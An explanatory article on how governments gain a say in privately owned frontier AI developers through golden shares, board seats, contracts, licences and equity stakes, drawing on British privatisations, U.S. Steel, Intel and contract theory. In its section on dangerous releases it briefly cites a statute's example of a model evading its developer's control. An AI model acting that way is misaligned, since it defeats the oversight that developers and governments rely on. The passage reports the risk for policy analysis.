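# State oversight of privately owned frontier AI developers: special shares, board seats, contracts and licences

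## What governments try to control in private AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known, and private shareholders own all three, directly or through a parent company. Governments buy these companies' products and worry about what they can do, and some now want a lasting say in the companies' decisions. Most of the legal tools for this are older than AI. British ministers used them in the 1980s to keep some control over oil, telephone and defence companies they were selling, and the American government used one in 2025 when it let a Japanese steelmaker buy U.S. Steel.

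A statute needs a more precise test than "most capable", so *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are classed as "large" and have heavier duties. Because a fixed number of operations will not mark the frontier for long, the act requires a state department to review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

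### Who decides inside a company

Shareholders own a company, directors sit on its board, and managers run it from day to day. Many large companies are incorporated in the American state of Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, unless the law itself or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter is the company's founding legal document and sets the rights of each class of shares.

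The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board sets long-term plans and hires and fires the executives, while shareholders must approve only some major transactions. Courts will not second-guess a board that acted carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out badly. A shareholder who dislikes a product launch therefore has little direct way to stop it, and can at most try to elect different directors.

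The exception for the charter allows a government to have a say, because a charter can require someone else's consent before the board takes a particular decision. A reserved decision is one that the company may not take without the government's consent.

### Five tools

Suppose a private company owns an island's only ferry service, which the islanders cannot do without. The island's council could use any of five tools to influence the company.

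- A special share, or golden share, is a share, usually a single one without economic value, that gives its holder a veto over listed company decisions. If the council held one, the ferry company could not sell its last boat until the council agreed.
- A government director is a board member whom the state has the right to appoint or approve. The council's choice would read the ferry company's board papers and cast one vote among several.
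- An undertaking is a binding promise to an authority, often in return for approval of a deal. A buyer of the ferry company might promise to keep the winter timetable so that the council lets the sale through.
- A contract protection is a term in a purchase agreement that guards the customer against losing what it depends on. The council, which pays for the school run, might insist on a year's notice before the company stops sailing.
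- A licence condition is a duty that comes with an official permission, and a company in breach of it can lose the permission. The harbour authority might let the ferry dock only while it carries enough lifeboats.

### How the special share became common

The special share spread with the British privatisations of the 1980s. When Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies to private investors, the share was a compromise that left ministers some say in how the companies were run (Hult, 2025, *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*). The early shares were modest. Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials, went private in February 1982 with a special share that shielded it from takeover while it adjusted. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the energy secretary gave up the share six years later because the company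 no longer needed the protection. The carmaker Jaguar barred any shareholder from holding more than 15%, and its special share let the government veto any change to that rule until the end of 1990 (Hansard, 1986).

Hansard (1985) lists eight companies in which the British government held special shares in July 1985. By December 1987 it held them in twelve. A parliamentary answer in Hansard from 2000 names 26 companies in which it still had a special share and more than 30 others, including the regional electricity and water companies of England and Wales, whose special shares had expired or been given up.

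Ministers did not always use their veto. Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, had a special share that gave the government voting control even if someone else owned most of the company. When the oil company BP bid for Britoil in December 1987, the Treasury said it would use the share to keep any bidder from controlling the board (NZPA-Reuter, *B.P. bid rejected*). BP bought about 80% of the ordinary shares anyway. In February 1988 the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, told Parliament that the government would not use the share as long as BP kept certain undertakings (Hansard, 1988). BP undertook to make Britoil's Glasgow office the headquarters for the two companies' British oil and gas production, and that the takeover would not reduce the number of employees in Aberdeen and Glasgow. The government would have a say in choosing the chairman and most of the non-executive directors, but BP alone would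 pick the chief executive.

John Smith, for the opposition, called this "window dressing" and reminded Lawson of earlier assurances that the share would protect Britoil's independence. Lawson replied that the government had won BP's promises because it held the share, and could still use it to remove Britoil's entire board if BP broke them. Smith was right that the share had not protected Britoil's independence, since the government chose not to use it to block BP's takeover. But it had some value in bargaining, because BP would have had little reason to promise anything without it.

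Other European governments copied this use of special shares, but the European Union's highest court struck down most of the copies as barriers to the free movement of capital. ECGI's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from a European research network on company governance, counts 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013, only two of which upheld the arrangement. Britain still holds special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, both defence companies. In China, state-backed bodies have taken small stakes with special rights in technology companies.

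In a privatisation, the state sets its rights while it still owns the company. The terms of the British special shares were in each company's articles of association, the British counterpart of a charter, as a minister confirmed in Hansard's *Golden Shares* (1987). Investors who disliked the government's veto could decline to buy or offer less.

Most AI developers have never been state-owned. Their founders and investors wrote the charters, and shareholders bought their shares on those terms. A government that later wants rights in the company must persuade it to grant them, perhaps in exchange for money or business, or compel it by passing a law or attaching conditions to something the company needs. U.S. Steel was also privately owned when the US government obtained its special share, but the government had leverage because the president could have blocked the company's takeover by a foreign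 buyer. It has no such leverage over an AI developer that is not for sale to a foreign buyer.

### The six decisions

Governments have sought a say in a great many company matters, down to the company's name. For frontier AI developers, six decisions matter most.

1. **Sale or foreign control.** A state may want to keep an unwelcome buyer from gaining the power to direct the company. Jaguar's 15% limit did this bluntly, by stopping every shareholder, foreign or British, from growing large.

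2. **Moving headquarters, staff or computing abroad.** U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or to transfer production or jobs out of the country, Fortune (2025) reported. For an AI developer the nearest things to a steel mill are its data centres and its research staff, and the staff can leave one by one.

3. **Transfer of model weights.** Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. A company that sells a mill no longer has it, whereas a company that hands over a copy of its weights goes on as before, and outsiders may notice nothing. The Californian act makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. That is a rule about theft and leaks, and it gives the state no veto over a transfer that the company itself has approved.

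4. **Release of a dangerous model.** The same act gives an idea of what "dangerous" can mean: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Expert help with a biological weapon is one route the act lists, and a model that evades its developer's control is another. The federal government has already intervened in releases. In mid-2026 Anthropic blocked all access to its Mythos and Fable models after an order from the Trump administration, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* relates, and restored it only when officials allowed. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, this time at the White House's request, according to Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5%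 stake*.

5. **Continued service to the state.** Once an army or a ministry has built its work around a model, the supplier can do harm simply by leaving, or by changing what it will allow. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, described the American government in 2026 as dependent on a company "with which it is openly at odds".

6. **Access for government evaluators.** Evaluators are specialists who test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, ideally before the public gets it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for giving the American government access up to 30 days before release, which the law firm Skadden describes in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The framework is voluntary. Another law firm, Pillsbury, points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance,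 so a developer may refuse.

The British special shares covered events such as takeovers, liquidations and large sales of assets. These events are rare, take months and produce documents that a minister has time to review before responding. Developers release models far more often, and model weights can cross a border over a network connection. A consent procedure that suits decisions 1 and 2 may therefore be too slow for decision 4 and may never detect a breach of the rules on decision 3.

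### A stake and a right to decide

Owning part of a company and having a say in its decisions are different things, and a government can have either without the other.

A government can keep a veto over some of a company's decisions after selling its ordinary shares, as Britain did with the telecommunications company Cable & Wireless. The government sold its last ordinary shares, 22.7% of the total, in December 1985. According to Cable & Wireless' *Privatisation History*, it kept one special share, dating from 1983, which carried no vote at general meetings. The company still needed the government's written consent to wind itself up, sell a material part of its assets, change certain articles or create shares with different voting rights. This requirement lasted until February 2002, more than sixteen years after the sale.

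A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the American government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. Intel announced that the holding would be passive, with no board seat and no other governance or information rights. The government stood to gain if the shares rose, as they did, but the purchase gave it no formal say in where Intel builds its factories or who runs them.

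Large voting stakes blur the distinction between a shareholding and a veto. In 2015 the French state raised its holding in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20% and, helped by a law that doubled the votes of long-term shareholders, blocked a resolution that Renault's board supported. France did this with ordinary shares, although R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, a 2026 essay from an American think tank, presents the case as a warning about golden shares. The essay also applies the term to OpenAI's proposal to give the government 5% of its equity. Without a veto over listed decisions, that stake would earn money for the public but leave all six decisions with the company.

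Veto rights are also sometimes mistaken for ownership. President Trump said that the government's golden share in U.S. Steel amounted to "51% ownership by Americans". Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, corrected this in WBUR's *The power of the golden share*, saying that the government has a right to be consulted and to veto certain major decisions, but the company remains privately owned.

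### Why some want these rights and others fear them

The case for giving governments a say in private AI companies rests on the state's dependence on AI and the danger AI poses to the public. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to rest entirely on private or foreign AI. The law professor Saule Omarova made a similar argument about large banks in a 2023 article that Hult quotes. She argued that the public may end up bearing the risks a bank takes, so it should have a seat where the bank decides how to manage them. The argument applies to AI developers with little change, since the damage from a dangerous model would fall mostly on people who own no part of the company.

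Opponents fear what a government would do with the power. R Street's essay argues that because people use AI's answers to form beliefs, a government with influence over a developer could shape public knowledge, as governments have done through radio licences and broadcasting rules. Kalash, who favours passive public stakes, also worries about political control and adds that a state cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once without firmly separating the roles. R Street's historical evidence is weaker than its argument about speech, because its three main cases, Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault, all concern large state shareholdings rather than vetoes over a short list of decisions. Such vetoes could still affect speech, even though none of the six decisions is about what a model may say, because a government that can hold back a release can ask for changes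 to the model's answers as a condition of allowing it.

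## Choosing between a veto, a contract and a licence

A government that wants a say in one of the six decisions can write down in advance what the company must do or keep the power to decide when the matter comes up. Statutes, contracts and licence conditions mostly do the first, and a veto does the second. Economists have long studied this choice, mainly to explain why companies buy some suppliers and sign contracts with others.

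### Gaps in contracts

A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, and describing even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, therefore distinguish specific rights over an asset, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out and belong to the asset's owner. Suppose a publisher orders copies of a book from a printer, and the contract has no provision for a second print run. If the book sells well, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more.

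The publisher can still offer to pay for another run. In Grossman and Hart's model the two always reach a bargain, so the books get printed whoever owns the press. But ownership affects how they divide the profit, and so what each of them does beforehand. A printer who has sold the press to the publisher expects a smaller share of the gains from improving it than one who still owns it, and so makes less effort. The publisher cannot solve this by promising to interfere only when necessary, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance.

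Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, applies the point to governments. If contracts were complete, a state could write everything it wanted from a private company into the contract and would have no reason to own the company. Since contracts have gaps, it matters who decides what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover.

A special share gives the government a veto over decisions listed in the charter, such as a sale of the company, and leaves other decisions to the owners. The charter need not say which sales are acceptable. A veto therefore suits decisions that the parties can foresee but cannot yet settle, and is of little use for any they fail to list.

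### Private firms doing public work

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should pay a private company to provide a public service and when it should run the service itself. Their main example is a prison. The government and a manager sign a contract for a basic service, which brings society a benefit of B₀ and costs the manager C₀. The manager can then put effort into two things that the contract does not cover:

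- Effort e goes into cutting costs. It saves the manager c(e) but lowers the quality of the service by b(e), for instance because the new guards are cheaper and less able.
- Effort i goes into improving the service, which is worth β(i) to society after deducting the cost of the improvement.

The benefit and the cost then become

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Each unit of effort also reduces the manager's payoff by 1. The government can see what the manager has done but cannot prove it to a court, so neither kind of effort can be a term of the contract.

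Society is best off when the manager increases each kind of effort until the last unit's benefit equals its cost. This means c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where c′(e) is the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′(e) and β′(i) are the corresponding changes in b and β.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. The government bears the loss of quality, so the owner ignores it and cuts too far, stopping only when c′(e) = 1. But the owner earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay more. In the model, they split the improvement's value equally, so the owner invests too little in improvements and stops when ½β′(i) = 1.

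If the government owns the prison, the manager is an employee and needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and lose only a fraction λ, between 0 and 1, of the benefit of the manager's ideas, so the two sides bargain over that fraction alone. The manager therefore puts in effort until (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. The manager now takes the loss of quality into account, because b′ appears in the first condition. But the manager also has a weaker motive to work on either kind of change.

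An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Let c(e) = 2√e and b(e) = e. The best level of cost-cutting effort is then 1/4. A private owner chooses 1, and an employee whom the government cannot replace (λ = 1) chooses 1/9. After subtracting the lost quality and the effort, cost cutting is worth 1/2 at the best level, 4/9 under public ownership and zero under private ownership.

In the model, private ownership does better when cutting costs does little harm. Public ownership does better when the harm nearly cancels the saving, as long as improvements matter little or employees pursue them as keenly as owners would. Hart and colleagues think prisons are close to the second case. American private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less, and even good contracts had only vague rules on the use of force. Over fifteen months in Tennessee,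 one private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. This evidence is thin because it covers only three prisons, which may have counted injuries differently, and the state's evaluators rated all three highly.

Weapons are an easier case for private supply, because a government can specify exact performance requirements in the contract and innovation matters a great deal. Frontier AI shares features with both the easier and the harder cases. Private developers have strong incentives to improve their models, and a government takeover of their work would probably weaken those incentives. But a developer can save money by cutting back on safety tests without breaking a promise to test "adequately", and much of the damage from a bad model would fall on other people.

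In the model, a special share is meant to make the manager ask permission for harmful changes but not for useful ones. It works only if the harmful change is on the list of decisions that need permission. A board votes on selling the company, but engineers and managers can reduce testing through many small choices that would never reach a minister.

### Four instruments compared

A licence has gaps, as a contract does. Hart and colleagues note that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract. The instruments differ in what happens when the text doesn't cover a situation, and in how far they reach. The table gives their usual features, though particular laws and agreements can change them.

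| | Statute | Special share | Contract | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every company that meets the definition | The company whose charter creates the share | The parties who signed | Whoever needs the permission |
| Who enforces it | A regulator or prosecutor, usually through the courts | The government as shareholder, through the courts if necessary | The government as customer, through the courts if necessary | The regulator that issued it |
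| Remedy | Fines and court orders | A court order that stops or undoes the decision | Damages or termination, sometimes an order to perform | Fines, suspension or loss of the permission |
| How long it lasts | Until the legislature changes it | Until a date in the charter, or until the government gives it up | Usually a fixed term | A fixed term, or until the regulator withdraws it |
| Whether it survives a sale | Yes, if the buyer meets the definition | Yes, if the company itself changes hands; a sale of assets escapes unless it is a reserved decision | Usually, if the company changes hands; a buyer of assets must agree to take it over | Often only if the regulator approves the new holder |
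| How fast it acts | Slow to pass, then in force for everyone at once | Within days, if the company asks first | Slow if the dispute goes to court | Within days, if the regulator may suspend first and hear objections later |

A special share is the only one of the four instruments that can be tailored to a single company and lets the government decide later. That is less of an advantage where a general law already serves the same purpose. ECGI cites research by Benjamin Werner on how European states responded when the EU's court ruled against their special shares. Britain gave up its shares in water and electricity companies, which already had regulators, and France could abandon its share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because it screened foreign investment in energy. Germany and Italy had no such substitute and resisted for years.

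The substitutes did not do everything the special shares had done. In Britain, the shares had capped voting in the regional electricity companies at 15%, and buyers acquired all but one of the twelve companies within two years of the shares expiring. Regulators still supervised the electricity supply, but the shares had also kept the companies independent. A government should therefore ask whether it wants to supervise the service, keep the company independent, or both before it decides that an existing law is enough.

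### The case for discretion and the reply

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, defends the government's veto rights in U.S. Steel, mainly on the ground that a veto is more flexible than the usual agreements with CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Those agreements set fixed limits on what a company may do. Under a veto, the company can bring the government a particular plan and try to persuade it not to object. Both sides can keep talking and respond to changes in the market or in the threat to national security.

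The comment also argues that the share makes the company something like the government's agent, with a duty to act loyally in the government's interest. But a veto only lets the government stop a listed decision. It does not make managers look for ways to serve the government's aims.

The government used its veto within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, with the loss of 800 jobs, and the Trump administration stopped the closure. Supporters can point out that the veto kept steelmaking capacity in the country, but outsiders cannot tell whether that was the motive, because a president who wanted to please steelworkers would have made the same decision.

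Tim Oswald argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (2025) that politicians can use a veto to please unions or voters, and that investors, knowing this, will pay less for shares in the company. This makes raising money more expensive for the company, and the discount applies to harmless investors as well as dangerous ones. Oswald would prefer governments to screen foreign investors under a general law, which can single out the buyers that pose a risk.

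Several finance professors made similar points when the Kent Clark Center surveyed them about the U.S. Steel share. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought clear laws and regulations control companies much better than government ownership and control do. Janice Eberly of Northwestern objected that no guidelines limit the share's use, and that it lets the government intervene long after approving the purchase. John Campbell of Harvard expected politicised decisions, as in Britain's nationalised industries. Ministers had far more power over those industries, however, than a list of vetoes provides.

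The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Golden share in US Steel could scare off foreign investors* reports that national security lawyers feared the golden share would deter investors. Robert Stambaugh of the University of Pennsylvania replied that it had not deterred Nippon Steel, which seems to have kept its offer price unchanged. But Nippon had already spent eighteen months trying to complete the purchase, and a buyer in that position will accept conditions that a new investor would not. A golden share that lowered the price investors would pay would do more harm to an AI developer that must keep raising money for computing than to a steelmaker whose new owner has already paid.

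Two judgments of June 2002 show that discretion need not be unlimited. In one, *Commission v France*, the European Court of Justice considered a decree that gave the French state rights in Elf Aquitaine. Anyone whose holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company needed a minister's approval, and the minister could also oppose the transfer of shares in four subsidiaries. The court accepted that securing oil supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim. But it ruled against France because the decree mentioned only "the national interest" and gave investors no idea when the minister would refuse.

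On the same day, the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's special shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could oppose a transfer of pipelines or a management decision that endangered the country's gas supply. The companies did not need prior approval. The minister had to act within strict time limits and give formal reasons, which a court could review.

Belgium thus kept what the *Harvard Law Review* comment sees as the main benefit of a veto, that the minister could judge each case as it arose, and avoided much of what Oswald fears. The judgments concern European rules on the movement of capital and do not bind an American president, but the Belgian conditions would be useful anywhere. A minister can still give respectable reasons for a political favour, but the conditions make the favour easier to challenge. The comment concludes that special shares may only rarely be the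 right solution, for deals of middling risk, because a very dangerous deal needs something stricter and a veto over a harmless one may drive the buyer away.

### When the veto holder knows too little

Both sides of this debate assume that the government knows enough to use its veto well. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are good. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because their interests partly overlap and a blind choice could be much worse. A boss who is well informed in one case out of five therefore has real authority in only that one case, although she formally makes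 every decision.

This gets worse when bosses are overloaded and decisions are urgent. A ministry with a veto over model releases would face both problems, because it would have to judge complicated systems that the developer knows far better, while the developer pressed for a quick answer.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to doubt that a veto creates dialogue. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's may tell her less if she can overrule him, since the information could help her do so. When their aims are close, her authority can encourage him to tell her more. A steelmaker and a government that both want a mill to prosper may well talk openly, but a developer in a hurry to release a model has less reason to volunteer the test results that would delay it.

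The following example is invented. A developer can save g = 40 by cutting its safety tests. If the government catches it, the developer loses the saving and a further L = 60 in fines, delay or lost business. Let p be the chance of being caught. The developer keeps 40 with probability 1 − p and loses 60 with probability p, so its expected gain is

(1 − p)g − pL

The expected result of cutting is positive when p is below g/(g + L) = 40/100 = 0.4. If the government catches half of all cuts, the expected result is 20 − 30 = −10.

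Now suppose that the government holds a veto over releases but sees only the developer's own summary of its tests, and would notice a cut one time in five. The expected gain from cutting is then 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20. The veto can deter the developer only by raising p or L. If p stays at one in five, the government needs an L above 160 to deter cutting, and if it would notice only one cut in twenty, it needs an L above 760. When the government refuses a release, the developer loses no more than that release is worth, so a veto alone may not impose a large enough loss. A government that wants to use the model itself will also hesitate to refuse.

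A poorly informed government also cannot simply refuse whenever it has doubts, because it would hold up careful and careless developers alike. Developers would then gain nothing by testing properly.

The formula assumes the developer cares only about money and leaves out the harm an accident would do to its business, so a real developer may behave better than the formula predicts. Even so, a government that must choose between a stronger veto and a few good evaluators should usually start with the evaluators.

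### An instrument for each decision

The choice depends on whether the government can say in advance what the developer should do, whether it will learn of a decision in time to act, and whether the same rule should bind the developer's competitors.

1. Sale or foreign control: a special share. A sale is hard to hide, and whether it is acceptable depends on a buyer whom nobody can name in advance. A law that screens foreign investment may be enough if the government worries only about foreigners, but such a law does not cover a domestic buyer.

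2. Moving headquarters, staff or computing abroad: a special share for headquarters and data centres, and a contract for staff. Closing a data centre is a single, visible decision, much like closing the Granite City works. A veto cannot stop researchers from resigning, but the company can promise in a contract to keep a certain number of them in the country, and pay if it falls short.

3. Transfer of model weights: a licence condition, under a statute that makes it a crime to transfer the weights without permission. The rule is simple enough to write in advance, and it should bind every developer and anyone who later acquires the weights. A veto covers only transfers that the company admits to. Compensation after a breach is also little help, because nobody can call back a copy. Hart and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear weapons: a government can dismiss a general as soon as it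 suspects treason, but with a private contractor it would have to wait for a clear breach, and that might be too late.

4. Release of a dangerous model: a licence condition. A veto over one developer would leave its competitors free to release something equally dangerous. A regulator can apply the same tests to all of them and build up the knowledge that a minister with an occasional veto would lack. In the United States, where the present framework is voluntary, this would take a new statute.

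5. Continued service to the state: a contract. The government is the customer and can specify the notice period, the permitted uses and the help it needs if the supplier leaves. A veto can keep a company from closing a service but cannot make it provide a good one. The difficulty is that a government's needs change, and each change the contract did not foresee means a new negotiation with a supplier that may refuse, as the US Department of War found when it clashed with Anthropic over military use in early 2026, a dispute that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

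6. Access for government evaluators: a statute, or a licence condition where a licensing system exists. Lawmakers can say in advance which models evaluators may test, when and for how long, and can demand the same of every developer. Where no such law exists, a government can ask for access in a purchase contract, though it will then reach only the companies that want its business. Access deserves priority over the other five, because it raises the chance of detection on which both a veto and a licence depend.

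## How a government obtains rights over a private company

A government can ask for rights over a company in return for something the company wants and the government can refuse, as in a privatisation, merger review, subsidy or rescue. Only legislation can impose such rights against the owner's will.

### Permission to buy or merge

A government is in the strongest position to obtain rights over a company when it is privatising it, because it can decline to sell. Germany kept a large ordinary shareholding when it privatised Deutsche Telekom in 1996, and R Street notes that the state is still a part-owner. A government would have to nationalise a frontier AI developer before it could use this route.

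The government can withhold permission in a merger review. Section 721 of the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president block or suspend a foreign purchase of an American company on national security grounds. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" with the parties. The usual result is a national security agreement. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, such agreements may require sensitive technology or citizens' data to stay in the United States, or let the government vet directors.

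Section 721 does not mention special shares. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, interprets the wording as broad enough to allow one, since the government may ask for it and the companies may abandon the deal rather than agree. The president obtained a veto in U.S. Steel this way. But a condition must reduce a risk that arises from the purchase. A promise to keep a data centre in the country meets this requirement when the buyer is foreign, but a veto over dangerous models is hard to justify on this basis because the models would be just as dangerous under the old owners.

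Some domestic deals also give officials leverage. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won promises from OpenAI in 2025 because they could have opposed its restructuring in court.

### Subsidies

A company that wants public money can expect conditions, but officials have only the powers that Congress gave them. The CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in 2021 and funded in 2022, lets the Commerce Department give companies grants and loans to make computer chips in the United States, and reclaim money from those that break their promises. It neither authorises nor forbids the department to take shares in return. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment in 2022 that would have required the department to take shares or rights to buy them, but the Senate did not adopt it.

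The legal case for taking shares rests on a clause that lets the department enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. Officials must also treat a share purchase as a form of financial assistance, which Lawfare considers a stretch but defensible. The Biden administration had legal doubts about taking shares and worried that most chipmakers would refuse the money and keep manufacturing in Asia. It settled for a portion of unexpectedly high profits from companies that received more than $150 million.

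Title III of the Defense Production Act is broader. It lets the president buy, or promise to buy, industrial resources and critical technology, and pay to develop the capacity to produce them, "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Congress must still appropriate the money. Title III does not mention shares either. The Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in economic development abroad, has the clearest authority, because Congress expressly allowed it in 2018 to buy minority stakes.

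### What the government got from Intel

By 2025 Intel had repeatedly delayed a factory in Ohio and was planning to lay off factory workers in Oregon and Arizona. According to Lawfare, the company plausibly could no longer keep the promises attached to its CHIPS grants. In that case the government could have demanded money back, but it made a deal for shares instead.

The government bought its 9.9% stake in Intel with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the American securities regulator dated 22 August, about $5.7 billion of this was CHIPS funding that the government would now pay early. The other $3.2 billion was from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply chips to the military, and depended on that programme's terms.

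The government's shares in Intel carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said shortly before the deal that they would not (OPB, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*, 2025). The Commerce Department must vote for the candidates and proposals that Intel's board recommends and against all others. It may vote freely only on proposals that would break the agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government or make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations under the deal. The holding therefore strengthens the board against the company's other shareholders, and Intel warned investors that their influence would shrink.

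The government also received a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. It covers 240.5 million shares at $20 each and lasts five years. The government can use it only if Intel's holding in its foundry business, which runs the chip factories, falls below 51%. The warrant cannot stop Intel from selling the factories, but it makes a sale expensive for the other shareholders. If the market price is P dollars, the government gains roughly

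240.5 million × (P − 20)

At $25 a share, this is about $1.2 billion. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports that the government's holding was worth $36 billion in April 2026, which implies a share price of about $83 and a gain of about $15 billion. The deterrent grew as Intel recovered. If the share price fell below $20, the deterrent would disappear, and Intel might be in enough trouble to want to sell its factories.

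In return, the government gave up existing conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, five days later, lists them: project milestones, the government's share of high profits, and workforce requirements beyond those in general law. Intel still may not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, or allow a change of control that favours certain foreign buyers. It also still faces limits on expanding chip production in some countries and on joint research with some foreign entities, and could have to repay the awards if it breaches them. All these restrictions come from the CHIPS Act and the grant contract, so the government would have them even if it owned no shares.

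According to Lawfare, the deal probably complied with the text of the CHIPS Act but went against its purpose, because the government released Intel from some of its duty to build factories. Intel may have privately promised to keep building. The government had a paper gain of $27 billion by April 2026, but the deal gave it less control over Intel than the grant conditions it replaced.

The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, an American mining company, was announced in July 2025 and gave the government more ways to influence the business. The government will receive stock and warrants that give it 15% of the company. The department also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's rare earths (metals used in strong magnets) and agreed to buy the magnets that MP Materials plans to make. According to Lawfare, the legal basis appears to be Title III of the Defense Production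 Act. The purchase commitments probably give the government more influence than the shares do, since a company has good reason to listen to a customer that also guarantees its prices.

### Rescues

A government that rescues a failing company can ask for almost anything the law permits, because the company has few other offers. By the mid-1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which Congress had set up to save the banks, owned stakes in about half of them. In 1980 the US government took warrants in the carmaker Chrysler as part of a rescue loan package, and sold them at a profit three years later. In 2008 and 2009 it acquired shares in banks and in General Motors under a programme that Congress had authorised. It lost roughly $10 billion on the General Motors shares, according to OPB.

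Governments generally planned to sell the stakes they took in a crisis once it had passed. The commentator scenarica writes in *The Shareholder's Brake* that officials made the 2008 stakes largely non-voting because they saw that a government that owned a company permanently would be compromised as its regulator.

A frontier AI developer could need a government rescue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. But a government that waits for a rescue to obtain rights has no say in the years before it, when the developer may be releasing its most dangerous models.

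### Why a company that agrees rarely sues

The main general limit on government shareholding is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency create or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only where a law specifically authorises it. Justice Department lawyers in the 1990s seem to have thought that the act might forbid agencies to buy shares in companies, especially controlling stakes. The one court that considered the act's scope was more lenient. The government can argue that its 9.9% stake in Intel does not give it control, and that a chipmaker does not act as an agency. The first argument would not help an official who took half of an AI developer without a new statute.

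A challenger could also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims powers of vast economic or political significance. The government might answer with Title III, whose exemption from existing law could override the 1945 act for defence purchases.

These arguments matter only if somebody brings them to court. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, their owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. Intel's board agreed to its deal, received its money sooner and shed obligations, so it has little reason to ask a judge to undo it. A lawsuit might instead come from a competitor, a shareholder whose stake the new shares diluted, or a company that lost a grant for refusing to hand over shares. Lawfare expects all three to face procedural hurdles.

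The resulting rights are less secure than they look. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive could later find its deal with the government unauthorised, and that the Commerce Department's promises do not bind other agencies. A company may also agree under pressure. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that in January 2026 the administration made some licences to sell AI chips to China conditional on receiving a share of the proceeds. Lawfare predicts that someone will sue if the government regularly demands company shares in exchange for contracts or permits.

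Section 1051 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would give the Pentagon express authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. AI developers are not on that list. *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, published in November 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 41 companies in which the administration had acquired or sought a stake, although 22 of the deals had only been announced. Cato wants Congress to drop Section 1051 but keep another section that would make the Pentagon show lawmakers the terms of its existing deals.

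### The Sanders bill

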